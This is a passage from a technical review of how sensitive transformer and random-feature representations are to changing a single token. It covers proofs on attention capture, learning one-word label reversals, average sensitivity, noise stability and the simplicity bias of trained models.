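Changing several words can have a large effect only if they make up a substantial share of the text. If m tokens change, each by at most √d, the total perturbation has length at most √(md), and the bound becomes a constant times √(m/n). Ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.1 for four changed words in a text of 400 and 0.5 for a hundred. For the effect to stay the same size as the text grows, m has to grow in proportion to n.

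Adding layers does not remove the decline. Theorem 2 covers a stack of L random fully connected layers with k neurons each, where k is proportional to nd and L grows more slowly than log k. The variance of the weights follows He initialisation, a standard rule that keeps the typical size of the outputs the same from layer to layer. The word sensitivity is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{e^{CL}}{\sqrt n}.$$

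For any fixed depth, this bound tends to zero as n grows, but its numerator can be very large. With the ReLU and k = nd, each layer can multiply a difference by up to 2√2, so eight layers contribute a factor of 4,096. At n = 400 the bound is then about 205, which is too loose to be useful for a ratio that is probably well below 1.

The bound grows exponentially with depth because it multiplies the layers' worst-case factors. This overstates the effect of depth, since the layers have independent weights. With He initialisation, a ReLU layer on average preserves the length of a small difference that is independent of the layer's weights. Bombari and Mondelli therefore expected depth to matter much less than the bound suggests. In their simulations with two, four and eight layers at d = 768, sensitivity fell quickly as n grew at every depth.

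### How one token captures attention

The random attention features map merges the query and key matrices into one matrix W and omits the value matrix:

$$\varphi(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XWX^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)X, \qquad W_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,1/d).$$

Theorem 3 assumes that n is at most some constant times d/log⁴d. The word sensitivity is then at least a positive constant, with probability at least 1 − exp(−c log²d). This holds for a change at any position, and Bombari and Mondelli argue that it would also hold with separate random query, key and value matrices.

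A single Δ has to change a large share of the n output rows to move the output by a constant fraction. When Δ is added to token i, token j's score for it rises by x_j^⊤WΔ/√d. If the score rises enough, nearly all of token j's attention goes to token i, and row j of the output becomes nearly equal to x_i + Δ. The proof has to show that some Δ does this to many tokens at once, without assuming anything about the text.

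The argument begins with a direction δ\* that has a large inner product with many tokens. For orthogonal tokens, δ\* could be their sum divided by √n, which has length √d and an inner product of d/√n with every token. A general text has no such formula, so Bombari and Mondelli draw δ at random from the space that the tokens span. For each token, the chance that the inner product is smaller than 0.1·d/√n in absolute value is less than one half, so on average fewer than half the tokens miss this threshold. At least one choice of δ therefore reaches it for more than half of them. Reversing the sign of δ if necessary makes the inner product positive for at least a quarter of all tokens.

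The next step splits δ\* into two directions that are far apart. If n is smaller than d, there is a vector v of length √d orthogonal to every token. The vectors δ₁ = (δ\* + v)/2 and δ₂ = (δ\* − v)/2 are a distance √d apart, but their inner products with each token are both half that of δ\*. The actual perturbations are Δ₁ = CW^⊤δ₁ and Δ₂ = CW^⊤δ₂, where the constant C keeps them within the budget. Because the scores multiply by W, the product WW^⊤ appears, and it acts roughly like the identity on vectors chosen independently of W. The score therefore rises by about C·x_j^⊤δ/√d, which is at least a constant times √(d/n), apart from a random error of order log d.

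The softmax now turns a high score into nearly complete attention. In a text of 200 tokens where all the other scores are 0, a score s gives the perturbed token a weight of eˢ/(eˢ + 199):

| Score of the perturbed token | Its attention weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

In the random layer the other scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 instead of all being 0, which slightly lowers the perturbed token's weight for a given score. A score of 8 then gives a weight of about 0.90. With high probability none of the other scores exceeds log d, and the condition on n makes the perturbed token's score at least of order log²d. As d grows, a constant fraction of the tokens therefore attend almost entirely to the perturbed token.

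The proof needs two perturbations because the original output might already be close to x_i + Δ₁, in which case capturing attention with the first would change little. The captured rows become approximately x_i + Δ₁ under one perturbation and x_i + Δ₂ under the other. These two vectors are at least a constant times √d apart, so an original row cannot be close to both. At least one perturbation therefore moves half or more of the captured rows by a distance proportional to √d, which changes the whole output by at least a constant times √(nd). Since the original output had length at most √(nd), the ratio is at least a constant.

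A residual connection would not change this conclusion. It adds X to the output, which at most doubles the upper bound on the denominator and changes the numerator by at most √d.

### Softmax and ReLU in simulation

In simulations with the same IMDb embeddings, the random attention layer's sensitivity remained above 1 even for long texts, at all three values of d. The proof can't account for this at such sizes, because its constants guarantee a rise in score of only about 0.025√(d/n), or 0.05 for d = 768 and n = 200. Receiving half of a token's attention at that length takes a score of nearly 6. The guaranteed rise would reach 6 only if d exceeded 11 million.

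Two explanations are more likely. One is that real embeddings share a common component, so Δ can draw attention from every token by pointing in a single direction. If each pair of embeddings has a cosine similarity of 0.1, a full-budget Δ aligned with the common component raises every token's score for the changed token by about √(0.1·d), which is 8.8 for d = 768. In a 200-token text, the changed token then receives about 95% of a typical token's attention. Drawing attention from many orthogonal tokens at once is much harder, and the theorem has to allow for such tokens because it covers every text.

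The other explanation is a small denominator. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) identifies a threshold for how widely random attention scores must vary before attention concentrates on a few tokens. For orthogonal tokens of length √d, the threshold is a standard deviation of √(2 log n), which is 3.3 for 200 tokens. Bombari and Mondelli's scores have a standard deviation of 1, so before the perturbation each token spreads its attention widely and each output is an average over many tokens. Averages of orthogonal tokens are short, so the whole output matrix has length about 1.65√d, however many rows it has.

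If the changed token captures the attention of one other token, that token's row moves by about 1.41√d, which alone gives a ratio of 0.86. Most of the other rows hardly change. With a residual connection, the denominator would be about √(nd), and the same movement would give a ratio of only 0.1 at n = 200. A sensitivity near 1 in a bare attention layer can therefore mean that changing one token has altered nearly every row or only one or two.

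To test the role of the softmax, Bombari and Mondelli replaced it with a ReLU and rescaled each row of weights to add up to 1. The sensitivity was generally lower and appeared to decrease with n. They did not prove that it does, but the arithmetic makes the reason clear. Under a ReLU, a token's weight is proportional to its score instead of the exponential of its score. Let the perturbed token have a score of 10 while the other scores vary normally with standard deviation 1:

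| Text length | Weight with softmax | Weight with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.01 |

To keep the same weight in a text ten times as long, a word needs a score ten times as high under the ReLU, but only 2.3 higher under the softmax.

### The condition on text length

Bombari and Mondelli considered the condition d/log⁴d = Ω(n) reasonable because a model's maximum context length tended to be smaller than its embedding dimension, citing BERT-Base, BERT-Large and Llama 2 as examples. That is no longer true of many models. The model card *Kimi K3* gives a context length of 1,048,576 tokens and a hidden dimension of 7,168. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a context of one million tokens, and a separate summary of its architecture, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, also gives a dimension of 7,168.

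The condition is asymptotic and has an unspecified constant, so no single model can strictly satisfy or violate it. It is still possible to calculate how large the constant would have to be for each model, using natural logarithms:

| Model | Context length n | Dimension d | n/d | Constant needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 512 | 768 | 0.67 | 1,300 |
| BERT-Large | 512 | 1,024 | 0.5 | 1,200 |
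| Llama 2 | 4,096 | 5,120 | 0.8 | 4,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,000,000 | 7,168 | 140 | 870,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,048,576 | 7,168 | 146 | 910,000 |

The theorem's condition is much stricter than n < d, even for the older models. With a constant of 1, it would allow less than one token at d = 768 and about one at d = 7,168. A constant large enough to cover Llama 2's context would allow about 4,900 tokens at d = 7,168, which is less than half a percent of Kimi K3's context.

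A second step of the proof can also fail when the newer models run at full context. When n is greater than d, the tokens can span the whole space, leaving no vector v at right angles to all of them. Theorem 3 therefore gives no guarantee for a million-token text at these dimensions. It may still apply to short prompts given to the same models, since n is the length of the actual text, not the maximum.

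Sensitivity can be high even without a guarantee. In the example with a common component, the available score is √(0.1·d), or about 27 at d = 7,168. The score needed to receive half the attention grows only like log n, and is about 14 for a million tokens. A single token could therefore capture most of the attention in a random softmax layer of that width. At d = 768, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3,900 tokens.

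Such a limit exists for any fixed d. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the attention scores in a row differ by at most δ, no token can have an attention weight above e^δ/n. With fixed model parameters and embeddings of bounded length, δ is bounded too, so every attention weight tends to zero as the text grows. Theorem 3 avoids this by letting d grow with n, which raises the largest score that a perturbation can produce.

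Veličković and colleagues also measured the spread of scores in two trained models on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average over attention heads was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. With 4,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 5.8 can give any one token at most about 8% of its attention. Some heads had much wider spreads, up to 33 in Gemma 7B, and the limit has no practical effect on them.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the same logarithmic rule for the score a token needs to keep a fixed share of attention. It proposes replacing the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, so that the required score no longer depends on n. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures over very large collections of documents to the thinning of attention. One remedy it examines is to multiply every score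 by a constant times log n, which compensates for the growing number of competing tokens.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also use different attention from the theorem's model. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use a form of softmax attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the other 69 are linear layers, which carry a state of fixed size through the text. The capture argument depends on the exponential in the softmax, so it doesn't apply to the linear layers.

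DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps the softmax but reduces the number of entries competing for attention. Some layers compress the keys and values fourfold and let each token attend to only the 1,024 best-scoring entries, along with a small window of recent tokens. Others compress them 128-fold and attend to all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. A changed token then needs a lower score to win attention, but it first has to influence an entry that it shares with other tokens, and in the sparse layers that entry has to be among those selected. It is not known whether the net effect raises or lowers word sensitivity, but the searches described earlier could be used to test this for random weights.

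### Learning a one-word reversal

These theorems are of practical interest for texts such as "I love her much" and "I love her smile", where one word changes the right answer. Bombari and Mondelli asked whether learning the correct label for one text helps a model label a version that differs by a single word and has the opposite meaning.

The model is f(X) = φ(X)^⊤θ, where φ is a fixed random map and θ is a trained linear readout. Training on N labelled texts gives the weights θ\*. The model then learns a new text X with label y = ±1. The altered text X′ = Xⁱ(Δ) has the label −y, and the model never trains on it. The error on X′ is the squared difference between the prediction and −y.

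In the simpler case, fine-tuning, gradient descent continues from θ\* on the new text alone until the model predicts y for it. The prediction for X′ changes as well:

$$f_{\text{new}}(X') = f_{\text{old}}(X') + \alpha\,\big(y - f_{\text{old}}(X)\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varphi(X')^\top\varphi(X)}{\|\varphi(X)\|_2^2}.$$

The number α is the share of the correction to X that carries over to X′. It differs from 1 by at most the word sensitivity 𝒮(X). In a random fully connected layer, 𝒮 is small for long texts, so the model applies what it learns about X almost unchanged to X′, even though the correct answer for X′ is the opposite.

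How badly this turns out depends on whether the model could already tell the two texts apart. Bombari and Mondelli use γ for the largest allowed difference between the old predictions, |f_old(X′) − f_old(X)| ≤ γ, with γ between 0 and 2. A value of 0 means that the model gave both texts the same prediction. A difference of 2 would be enough for it to label both correctly, and the theorems exclude that case. Theorem 4 gives

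$$\text{error on } X' \;>\; (2-\gamma)^2 - O(1/\sqrt n)$$

for every position i and every Δ within the budget that respects γ. It keeps the conditions of Theorem 1 and also requires that the old prediction for X does not grow with n.

Suppose γ = 0, both old predictions are 0, and y = +1. Fine-tuning raises the prediction for X to 1 and, in a long text, the prediction for X′ to almost 1. The correct value for X′ is −1, so its prediction is now off by almost 2, and the squared error rises from 1 to almost 4. At n = 400, the ReLU bound of 0.14 from above gives an α of at least 0.86 and a squared error of at least 3.4.

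If the old predictions are 0.5 for X and −0.5 for X′, then γ is 1. Fine-tuning adds 0.5 to both, so the prediction for X′ becomes 0 and the error is (2 − 1)² = 1.

Theorem 5 gives the same bound when the model is retrained from scratch on all N + 1 texts, but it needs stronger assumptions. The training texts must be independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and no heavy tails, ρ must be non-linear, and the number of neurons must exceed the number of texts by a factor that grows slightly faster than log³N. The retrained model then fits every training label exactly. The proof replaces α with a similar ratio, computed after removing the part of φ(X) that the other training texts can account for. Embeddings with a common component do not have mean zero, so meeting that assumption with real text would require subtracting the average first.

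The paper's abstract claims that random features "provably cannot learn to distinguish" sentences that differ in a single word. This is broader than the theorems, which concern a model trained on only one of the two sentences. With both in the training set and enough neurons, a linear readout could fit both labels, but it would need large weights along the small difference between the two representations.

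The restriction on γ matters too. Without it, someone could choose a Δ that exploits the existing readout and pushes the old predictions apart, a weakness of random features known from work on adversarial examples. This becomes impossible when the text is long enough compared with the training set. Bombari and Mondelli show that the predictions of the retrained model satisfy

$$|f(X') - f(X)| = O\big(\sqrt{N/n}\big),$$

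because the representation moves by at most a constant times √(k/n) and the readout, trained on labels of ±1, has length at most a constant times √(N/k). They describe the fully connected model as robust to any one-token change when n is comparable to N or larger. The bound guarantees this only when n is much larger, since at n = N it is merely a constant. Robustness of this kind is of no use for the task, as the model gives the same answer to a text and its opposite.

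There is no corresponding theorem for random attention. Theorem 3 shows that the argument for why fully connected features fail doesn't apply to attention, but it doesn't show that attention succeeds. If both predictions start at 0, a complete reversal requires α = −1. Since α differs from 1 by at most 𝒮(X), the word sensitivity must be at least 2, but the theorem guarantees only some positive constant. The representation must also move in a particular direction, roughly opposite to φ(X), and a large movement isn't necessarily in that direction.

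Bombari and Mondelli therefore tested the attention model on IMDb reviews, using the first 40 or 120 tokens of each, d = 768, and training sets of 100, 700 and 1,300 reviews. In each simulation they drew a random set of reviews, trained the readout, and searched for a change Δ to the first token, using gradient descent on (α + 1)² to push α towards −1. For retraining they used the corresponding ratio in place of α. They plotted the error on the altered review against the smallest γ that the old predictions allowed.

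| Random map | Tokens | Error on the altered review |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40 | Never below (2 − γ)²; near 0 only when γ was close to 2 |
| Attention with softmax | 40 and 120 | Mostly below (2 − γ)²; sometimes near 0 even with γ close to 0 |
| Attention with ReLU | 120 | Often below (2 − γ)²; small only when γ was large |

Fine-tuning and retraining gave similar results. So a random softmax layer with a trained linear readout can learn one label from a text and correctly give the opposite label to a copy with one token changed, even when it could not tell the two apart beforehand.

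The results depended heavily on the choice of search. When Bombari and Mondelli directly minimised the error on the altered review, they found low errors only where γ was already large, for all three maps. That search tends to find changes that the old readout already responds to. Adding a penalty on γ brought more of the attention results below (2 − γ)², but making both the error and γ small remained difficult. Adding the same penalty to the search on α worked better.

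These experiments show that a search using the model's own weights can find a suitable Δ, but they don't show that any real word has the same effect. The altered text has the opposite label by definition, whether or not a reader would judge the meaning reversed. The negative result for fully connected layers does cover real words within the budget, as long as γ is below 2.

Later theorems about attention cover models whose attention weights are trained. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, studied a task in which the correct output is the average of a few tokens, and the choice of tokens varies from one input to the next. They proved that a one-layer transformer learns this task by gradient descent, and that fully connected networks fail on average, not just on the hardest inputs.

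Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, studied a problem closer to detecting a single word. In their model, a positive text has a fixed signal vector added to a few randomly placed tokens, and everything else is noise. A linear classifier that averages the n tokens dilutes the signal, so it can detect the signal reliably only if the signal's strength grows faster than √n. For an attention layer with well-chosen weights, growth like log n is enough. At n = 10,000, √n is 100 and log n is about 9.

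Barnfield and colleagues also proved that two steps of gradient descent are enough to partly align the attention weights with the signal. Their training fits the weights to a fixed signal, whereas in Bombari and Mondelli's theorem the perturbation has to be matched to random weights. Their setting is therefore closer to how a language model could come to respond strongly to the words that matter.

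## Averages instead of worst cases

Bombari and Mondelli proved that a random attention layer stays highly sensitive to a single token however long the text is. Other researchers report that transformers, both random and trained, tend to compute functions of low sensitivity. These findings don't conflict, because they concern two different quantities that are both called sensitivity. The second group measures average sensitivity, which is how often changing one input changes the answer.

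### Influence and average sensitivity

Average sensitivity comes from the study of Boolean functions. Such a function f takes n inputs, each either −1 or 1, and returns −1 or 1. Let x^{⊕i} be the input x with its i-th entry flipped. The influence of entry i and the average sensitivity of f are

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\Big(\frac{f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})}{2}\Big)^2\right], \qquad I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Inf}_i[f],$$

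where all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. The squared term is 1 if the flip changes the output and 0 otherwise, so the influence is the probability that flipping entry i changes the output. The average sensitivity, also known as total influence, is the expected number of entries that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Dividing it by n gives the chance that flipping one randomly chosen entry changes the output.

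The function f(x) = x₁ depends only on the first bit, which has influence 1. The other bits have influence 0, so the average sensitivity is 1 for every n. Parity, the product of all the entries, changes sign with every flip, so its average sensitivity is n, the maximum.

For odd n, majority returns the sign of the sum of the entries. If the entries are votes, a voter is pivotal when the other n − 1 votes split evenly. According to *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024), this happens with probability close to √(2/(πn)). Multiplying by n gives an average sensitivity of about √(2n/π). *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that no monotone function (one in which an extra vote for a candidate never hurts that candidate) has a higher average sensitivity than majority.

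| Function | Average sensitivity | Value at n = 101 | Most sensitive input at n = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about √(2n/π) | 8.0 | 51 |
| Parity | n | 101 | 101 |

In a majority vote with 101 voters, an average of 8 voters could each reverse the result by switching sides, but no individual election has exactly 8 such voters. In about 84% of elections, no single voter could change the result. In the other 16%, the margin is one vote, and any of the 51 voters on the winning side could reverse it.

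Average sensitivity also measures how many inputs a function combines at once. Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The majority of three votes, for example, is

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

Each squared weight is 1/4. Three of the products contain one input and the last contains three, so the average number of inputs per product is ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 3 = 1.5. This average, known as the average degree, always equals I[f].

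### Random and trained transformers

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They gave both kinds of network random weights, fed them bit strings, usually 20 bits long, and estimated I[f]/n, which is close to 0.5 for a randomly chosen Boolean function.

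When the initial weights came from a wide distribution, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, most transformers had very low average sensitivity and LSTMs had much higher values. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners use, both had low average sensitivity, and that of transformers was somewhat lower. In a separate test on strings of five bits, about one in 30,000 random LSTMs computed parity exactly, while none of 10 million random transformers did.

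Bhattamishra and colleagues do not have a full explanation, but they noticed that attention in the random transformers was close to "hard", meaning each position attended to essentially one token. Most flips don't affect an output that depends on only a few tokens, although changing one of those tokens could alter it completely.

The difference persisted after training on Boolean data. When trained on random labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits, transformers reached zero training error with less sensitive functions than LSTMs. They also did better when the correct function was insensitive. Transformers generalised well on the parity of 4 relevant bits out of 40, while LSTMs fitted the training data but stayed near chance on new strings. LSTMs succeeded on the parity of all 40 bits, but transformers struggled.

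Bhattamishra and colleagues had to adapt the definition for real text because a word has many possible replacements. They trained classifiers on film reviews, replaced each word in turn with ten random words from the vocabulary, and recorded how often the predicted label changed. Models whose predictions changed more often tended to have a larger generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. This correlation doesn't show whether sensitivity causes overfitting or results from it.

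They also tried adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 15 in every coordinate to each word's embedding, but this version of the measure did not track the gap. If the embeddings kept the software's default variance of 1, the noise was nearly four times as long as the embedding, well beyond the budget in word sensitivity. The test is therefore weak evidence about smaller continuous perturbations.

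The advantage of transformers over LSTMs also did not carry over to either review dataset, where trained transformers were no less sensitive than trained LSTMs. Bhattamishra and colleagues report this as evidence against their hypothesis.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Earlier researchers had built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but training rarely finds such a solution for long inputs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this by showing that the weights that compute a sensitive function are unusually fragile.

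If attention averages n bits, flipping one bit moves the average by only 2/n. Parity requires opposite answers for these two nearly equal averages, so the network has to amplify the difference. Layer normalisation can do so because it divides each vector by the spread of its coordinates, and a small spread makes the result large. Hahn and Rofin define the blowup of an input as a product over layers, taking from each layer the largest value of 1 plus this amplification factor. They prove that

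$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{I[f]}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where H is the number of attention heads per layer and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost like √n, so longer inputs require larger weights or more amplification. For the one-bit function and majority it does not grow. Near-ties in majority still need amplification, since a single vote can then decide the result. (Hahn and Rofin put the sensitivity of a near-tie at n, but only voters on the winning side can reverse it, so the correct figure is about n/2.)

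Amplification also magnifies errors in the weights. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin add a random vector η of length r to all the weights θ of a transformer T, apart from its position vectors, and calculate the average squared change in the output:

$$\mathrm{Sharpness}(r,n) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\eta\|=r}\big(T_{\theta+\eta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

For a transformer with L layers, embedding dimension d > 12L and outputs of ±1, they prove

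$$\lim_{r\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\mathrm{Sharpness}(r,n) \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{I[T]}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

The last term is small for wide networks, so the bound for parity is close to 1, the squared error of always answering 0. Any change to the weights, however small, ruins the answers once the input is long enough. There is no such bound for majority, because √n/n tends to zero.

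Sensitive transformers occupy a tiny part of the space of possible weights, so random initialisation seldom produces one, and gradient descent has to find the right weights very precisely. Slightly wrong weights can work at the training length but fail on longer strings.

The experiments agree with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, and sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for the one-bit function, majority and the mean of the bits. When the model output the running parity after each bit, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of about 300. Each step then depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input, so its average sensitivity is 2.

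The theorem concerns models without causal masking that compute functions with a single output, in the limit of very long inputs. It describes the shape of the loss around a solution but does not prove what training will do.

### A few tokens with most of the influence

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, object to average sensitivity on two grounds. The first is that flipping a bit has no natural counterpart for real-valued inputs such as embeddings. They therefore use geometric influence, which replaces the flip with a derivative:

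$$I^{\mathcal G}[f] = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The expectation is over a chosen distribution of inputs. Geometric influence and average sensitivity can differ even for simple functions. For example, the mean of n bits has a derivative of 1/n in each input, so its geometric influence is 1 for every n. Its average sensitivity is 1/n because the definition squares each change before summing. Geometric influence also shares the Jacobian's weakness when the softmax is saturated.

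The second objection is that average sensitivity does not explain how few tokens matter in trained models. Haris and colleagues measured the geometric influence of each token in 256-token inputs to GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Only 5 to 10 tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, though every token had some influence.

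They contrast this with Friedgut's junta theorem, which states that a Boolean function with average sensitivity I agrees, on all but a fraction ε of inputs, with a function that depends on at most 2^{O(I/ε)} of its variables. They calculate that the theorem allows up to 1,024 influential tokens.

This comparison is weak. A limit of 1,024 is uninformative for a text of 256 tokens, and at most ten tokens can each hold a tenth of any total. The influence is still concentrated, since five such tokens hold at least half of it, while an even split would give each token 0.4%. But this is not a reason to abandon average sensitivity, because under either definition the influences of individual tokens can reveal concentration and their sum cannot.

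### Noise stability

As an alternative, Haris and colleagues propose noise stability, which disturbs every input at once. X is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and Y is a noisy copy whose entries have correlation ρ with those of X:

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)], \qquad Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where Z is fresh noise. At ρ = 0.9, the distance from X to Y is about 45% of the length of X. A function that multiplies k different inputs together has stability ρᵏ, which is 0.9 for one input and 0.12 for twenty. High stability therefore means that f depends mostly on terms of low degree, which combine few inputs or use low powers of them. It gives no figure for any single token.

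Lemma 1 turns this into a bound. Suppose the stability is at least (1 − δ)‖f‖², where ‖f‖² is the mean of f(X)², and let W be the share of ‖f‖² in terms of degree T or higher. Noise multiplies each of those terms by at most ρᵀ, so

$$1-\delta \le 1-(1-\rho^T)W, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W \le \frac{\delta}{1-\rho^T}.$$

To guarantee that W is at most ε, for some ε greater than δ, it is enough that

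$$T \ge \log_{1/\rho}\frac{1}{1-\delta/\varepsilon}.$$

The paper's main text gives log_{1/ρ}(1 − δ/ε) instead, which is negative and would make the condition true for every T. The proof in the appendix has the correct expression. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the correct threshold is 6.6 rather than −6.6, so terms of degree 7 or higher make up at most a tenth of the total.

Haris and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the weight at degree 15 and above for four models with 256-token inputs. They label the figures as percentages:

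| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity | Second bound divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 6 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |

Noise stability gives the tighter bound in each case. Both columns are upper bounds, so they do not show the actual weight. Lemma 1 also assumes independent normal inputs, which real embeddings are not.

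For a single attention layer with random weights and widely spread scores, Haris and colleagues find that each token attends to a single token as d grows. The noisy copy gives a related output only if the same token is selected again. With two tokens and ρ = 0.9, this happens about 80% of the time, which lowers the stability from 0.9 to 0.72 of its maximum. The selected token changes more often in longer texts because there are more tokens to select from. Random attention can therefore be unstable under typical noise as well as under a worst-case vector.

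The analysis of deep ReLU networks, which suggests that stability falls layer by layer towards 2/(3π), or 0.21, is less convincing because it mixes the effect of noise with shrinking outputs. A ReLU halves the average squared size of its input, so the formula gives 0.5 after one layer even when X and Y are identical. If each layer's output is rescaled to its original size, the correlation between the two copies rises towards 1.

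### Training for stability

Haris and colleagues also used noise stability in training. They randomly replaced some tokens of each input and added a loss term that rewards similar outputs for the original and altered inputs. With this term, a small transformer learning addition modulo 113 generalised after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. When trained to predict the next token of Wikipedia text, it reached 70% accuracy after 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

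The reported gains of 36% and 75% are calculated differently. The first run took 27% fewer steps, which makes it 36% faster, and the second took 75% fewer steps, which makes it four times as fast. The Wikipedia experiment was also tiny, with 1,000 training examples and a vocabulary of 500 tokens.

It is not clear why the method helps with addition. At the setting used, the random replacement leaves both numbers unchanged only about 39% of the time. In most of the other cases the correct answer changes, yet the extra term still rewards the model for giving similar outputs. Haris and colleagues call the speed-up unexpected and leave the explanation to future work.

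### When low sensitivity prevents learning

A tendency towards insensitive functions can also stop a model from finding the right answer. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings after flipping each bit with probability p, but took the labels from the clean strings. They then tested the models on clean strings.

Noise of this kind can make a simpler function the best predictor. Suppose the label is 1 only if four particular bits are all 1, and p is 0.3. Even when a model sees four ones, the chance that all four were originally ones is 0.7⁴, or 0.24. The best prediction is therefore always "no", a constant function with zero sensitivity. For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues derive the approximate average sensitivity of the best predictor on noisy inputs. Their formula simplifies to

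$$\frac{2n}{\pi}\arctan(1-2p).$$

This is 0.5n without noise, 0.43n at p = 0.1 and 0.30n at p = 0.25.

Parity and majority with an odd number of relevant bits are exceptions, because for each, the best predictor under noise is the function itself. Transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy data, and on majority of five bits the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits, transformers typically came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings while still giving wrong answers on clean ones.

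That failure alone does not show a preference for low sensitivity, since any model that minimises its loss would converge on the more accurate predictor. Peters and colleagues therefore picked a target function that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much less sensitive alternative. Transformers still converged on the alternative. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity helped some transformers learn the target, but only for a narrow range of strengths. (The abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, the reverse of what the experiment used.) The term did not help transformers learn the majority of four bits, where the simpler predictor was far more accurate on the noisy data.

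These results required fairly high noise rates and independent flips. Whether errors in ordinary training text have the same effect is an open question.

### How both findings can be true

The theorem about random attention and the experiments on average sensitivity differ in what they change, how they summarise the results and what they observe:

| | Word sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
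| Change | Any vector within the budget | One bit flip |
| Summary | Maximum over positions and vectors, for one text | Sum over positions, averaged over random inputs |
| Observed | Movement of the representation | Change in the output label |

The kind of change matters because each position in a bit string has only one alternative value. Flipping a bit therefore shifts the embedding by a fixed vector, and there is no reason to expect random weights to amplify it. A search for the worst case can instead choose a vector that the given weights do amplify.

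A representation can also move very little while the label changes every time. One example is the identity map on a string of 100 bits, each ±1, followed by a readout that computes parity. Flipping one bit moves the representation by 20% of its length (2/√100), and this share shrinks as the string grows. The average sensitivity of the label is 100, the highest possible, because every flip changes the parity.

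The map that keeps only the first embedding shows the opposite combination. Its word sensitivity is 1 at every length, but a label read from that embedding depends on one bit, so the label's average sensitivity is 1 out of a possible n.

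## What trained models show across layers and context lengths

Experiments on trained language models mostly find that the effect of changing one token grows from layer to layer. Several theorems and experiments suggest that the effect fades in long inputs. This seems to conflict with the theorem that a random attention layer stays sensitive to a single token as texts get longer.

### Growth with depth

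Bombari and Mondelli tested a pretrained BERT-Base on the abstract of their own paper, about 200 tokens long. They computed a direction from the first layer's attention weights, added a vector in that direction to the embedding of the 42nd token, and recorded the relative change in the representation at every layer. The change was already large after the first layer and grew in deeper ones. As a control, they also plotted the change caused by Gaussian noise of the same norm.

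The early jump occurs because the perturbation was designed to draw attention to the altered token. If all 200 input rows have the same length and Δ is as long as one of them, Δ changes the input by 1/√200, or about 7%. But when the other tokens attend mainly to the altered one, the second layer starts from 200 altered vectors instead of one.

The measure is relative, so longer hidden vectors cannot explain the growth. But the test covers only one text, one position and one artificial vector. Without texts of other lengths, it cannot show whether a trained BERT's sensitivity would persist in longer texts.

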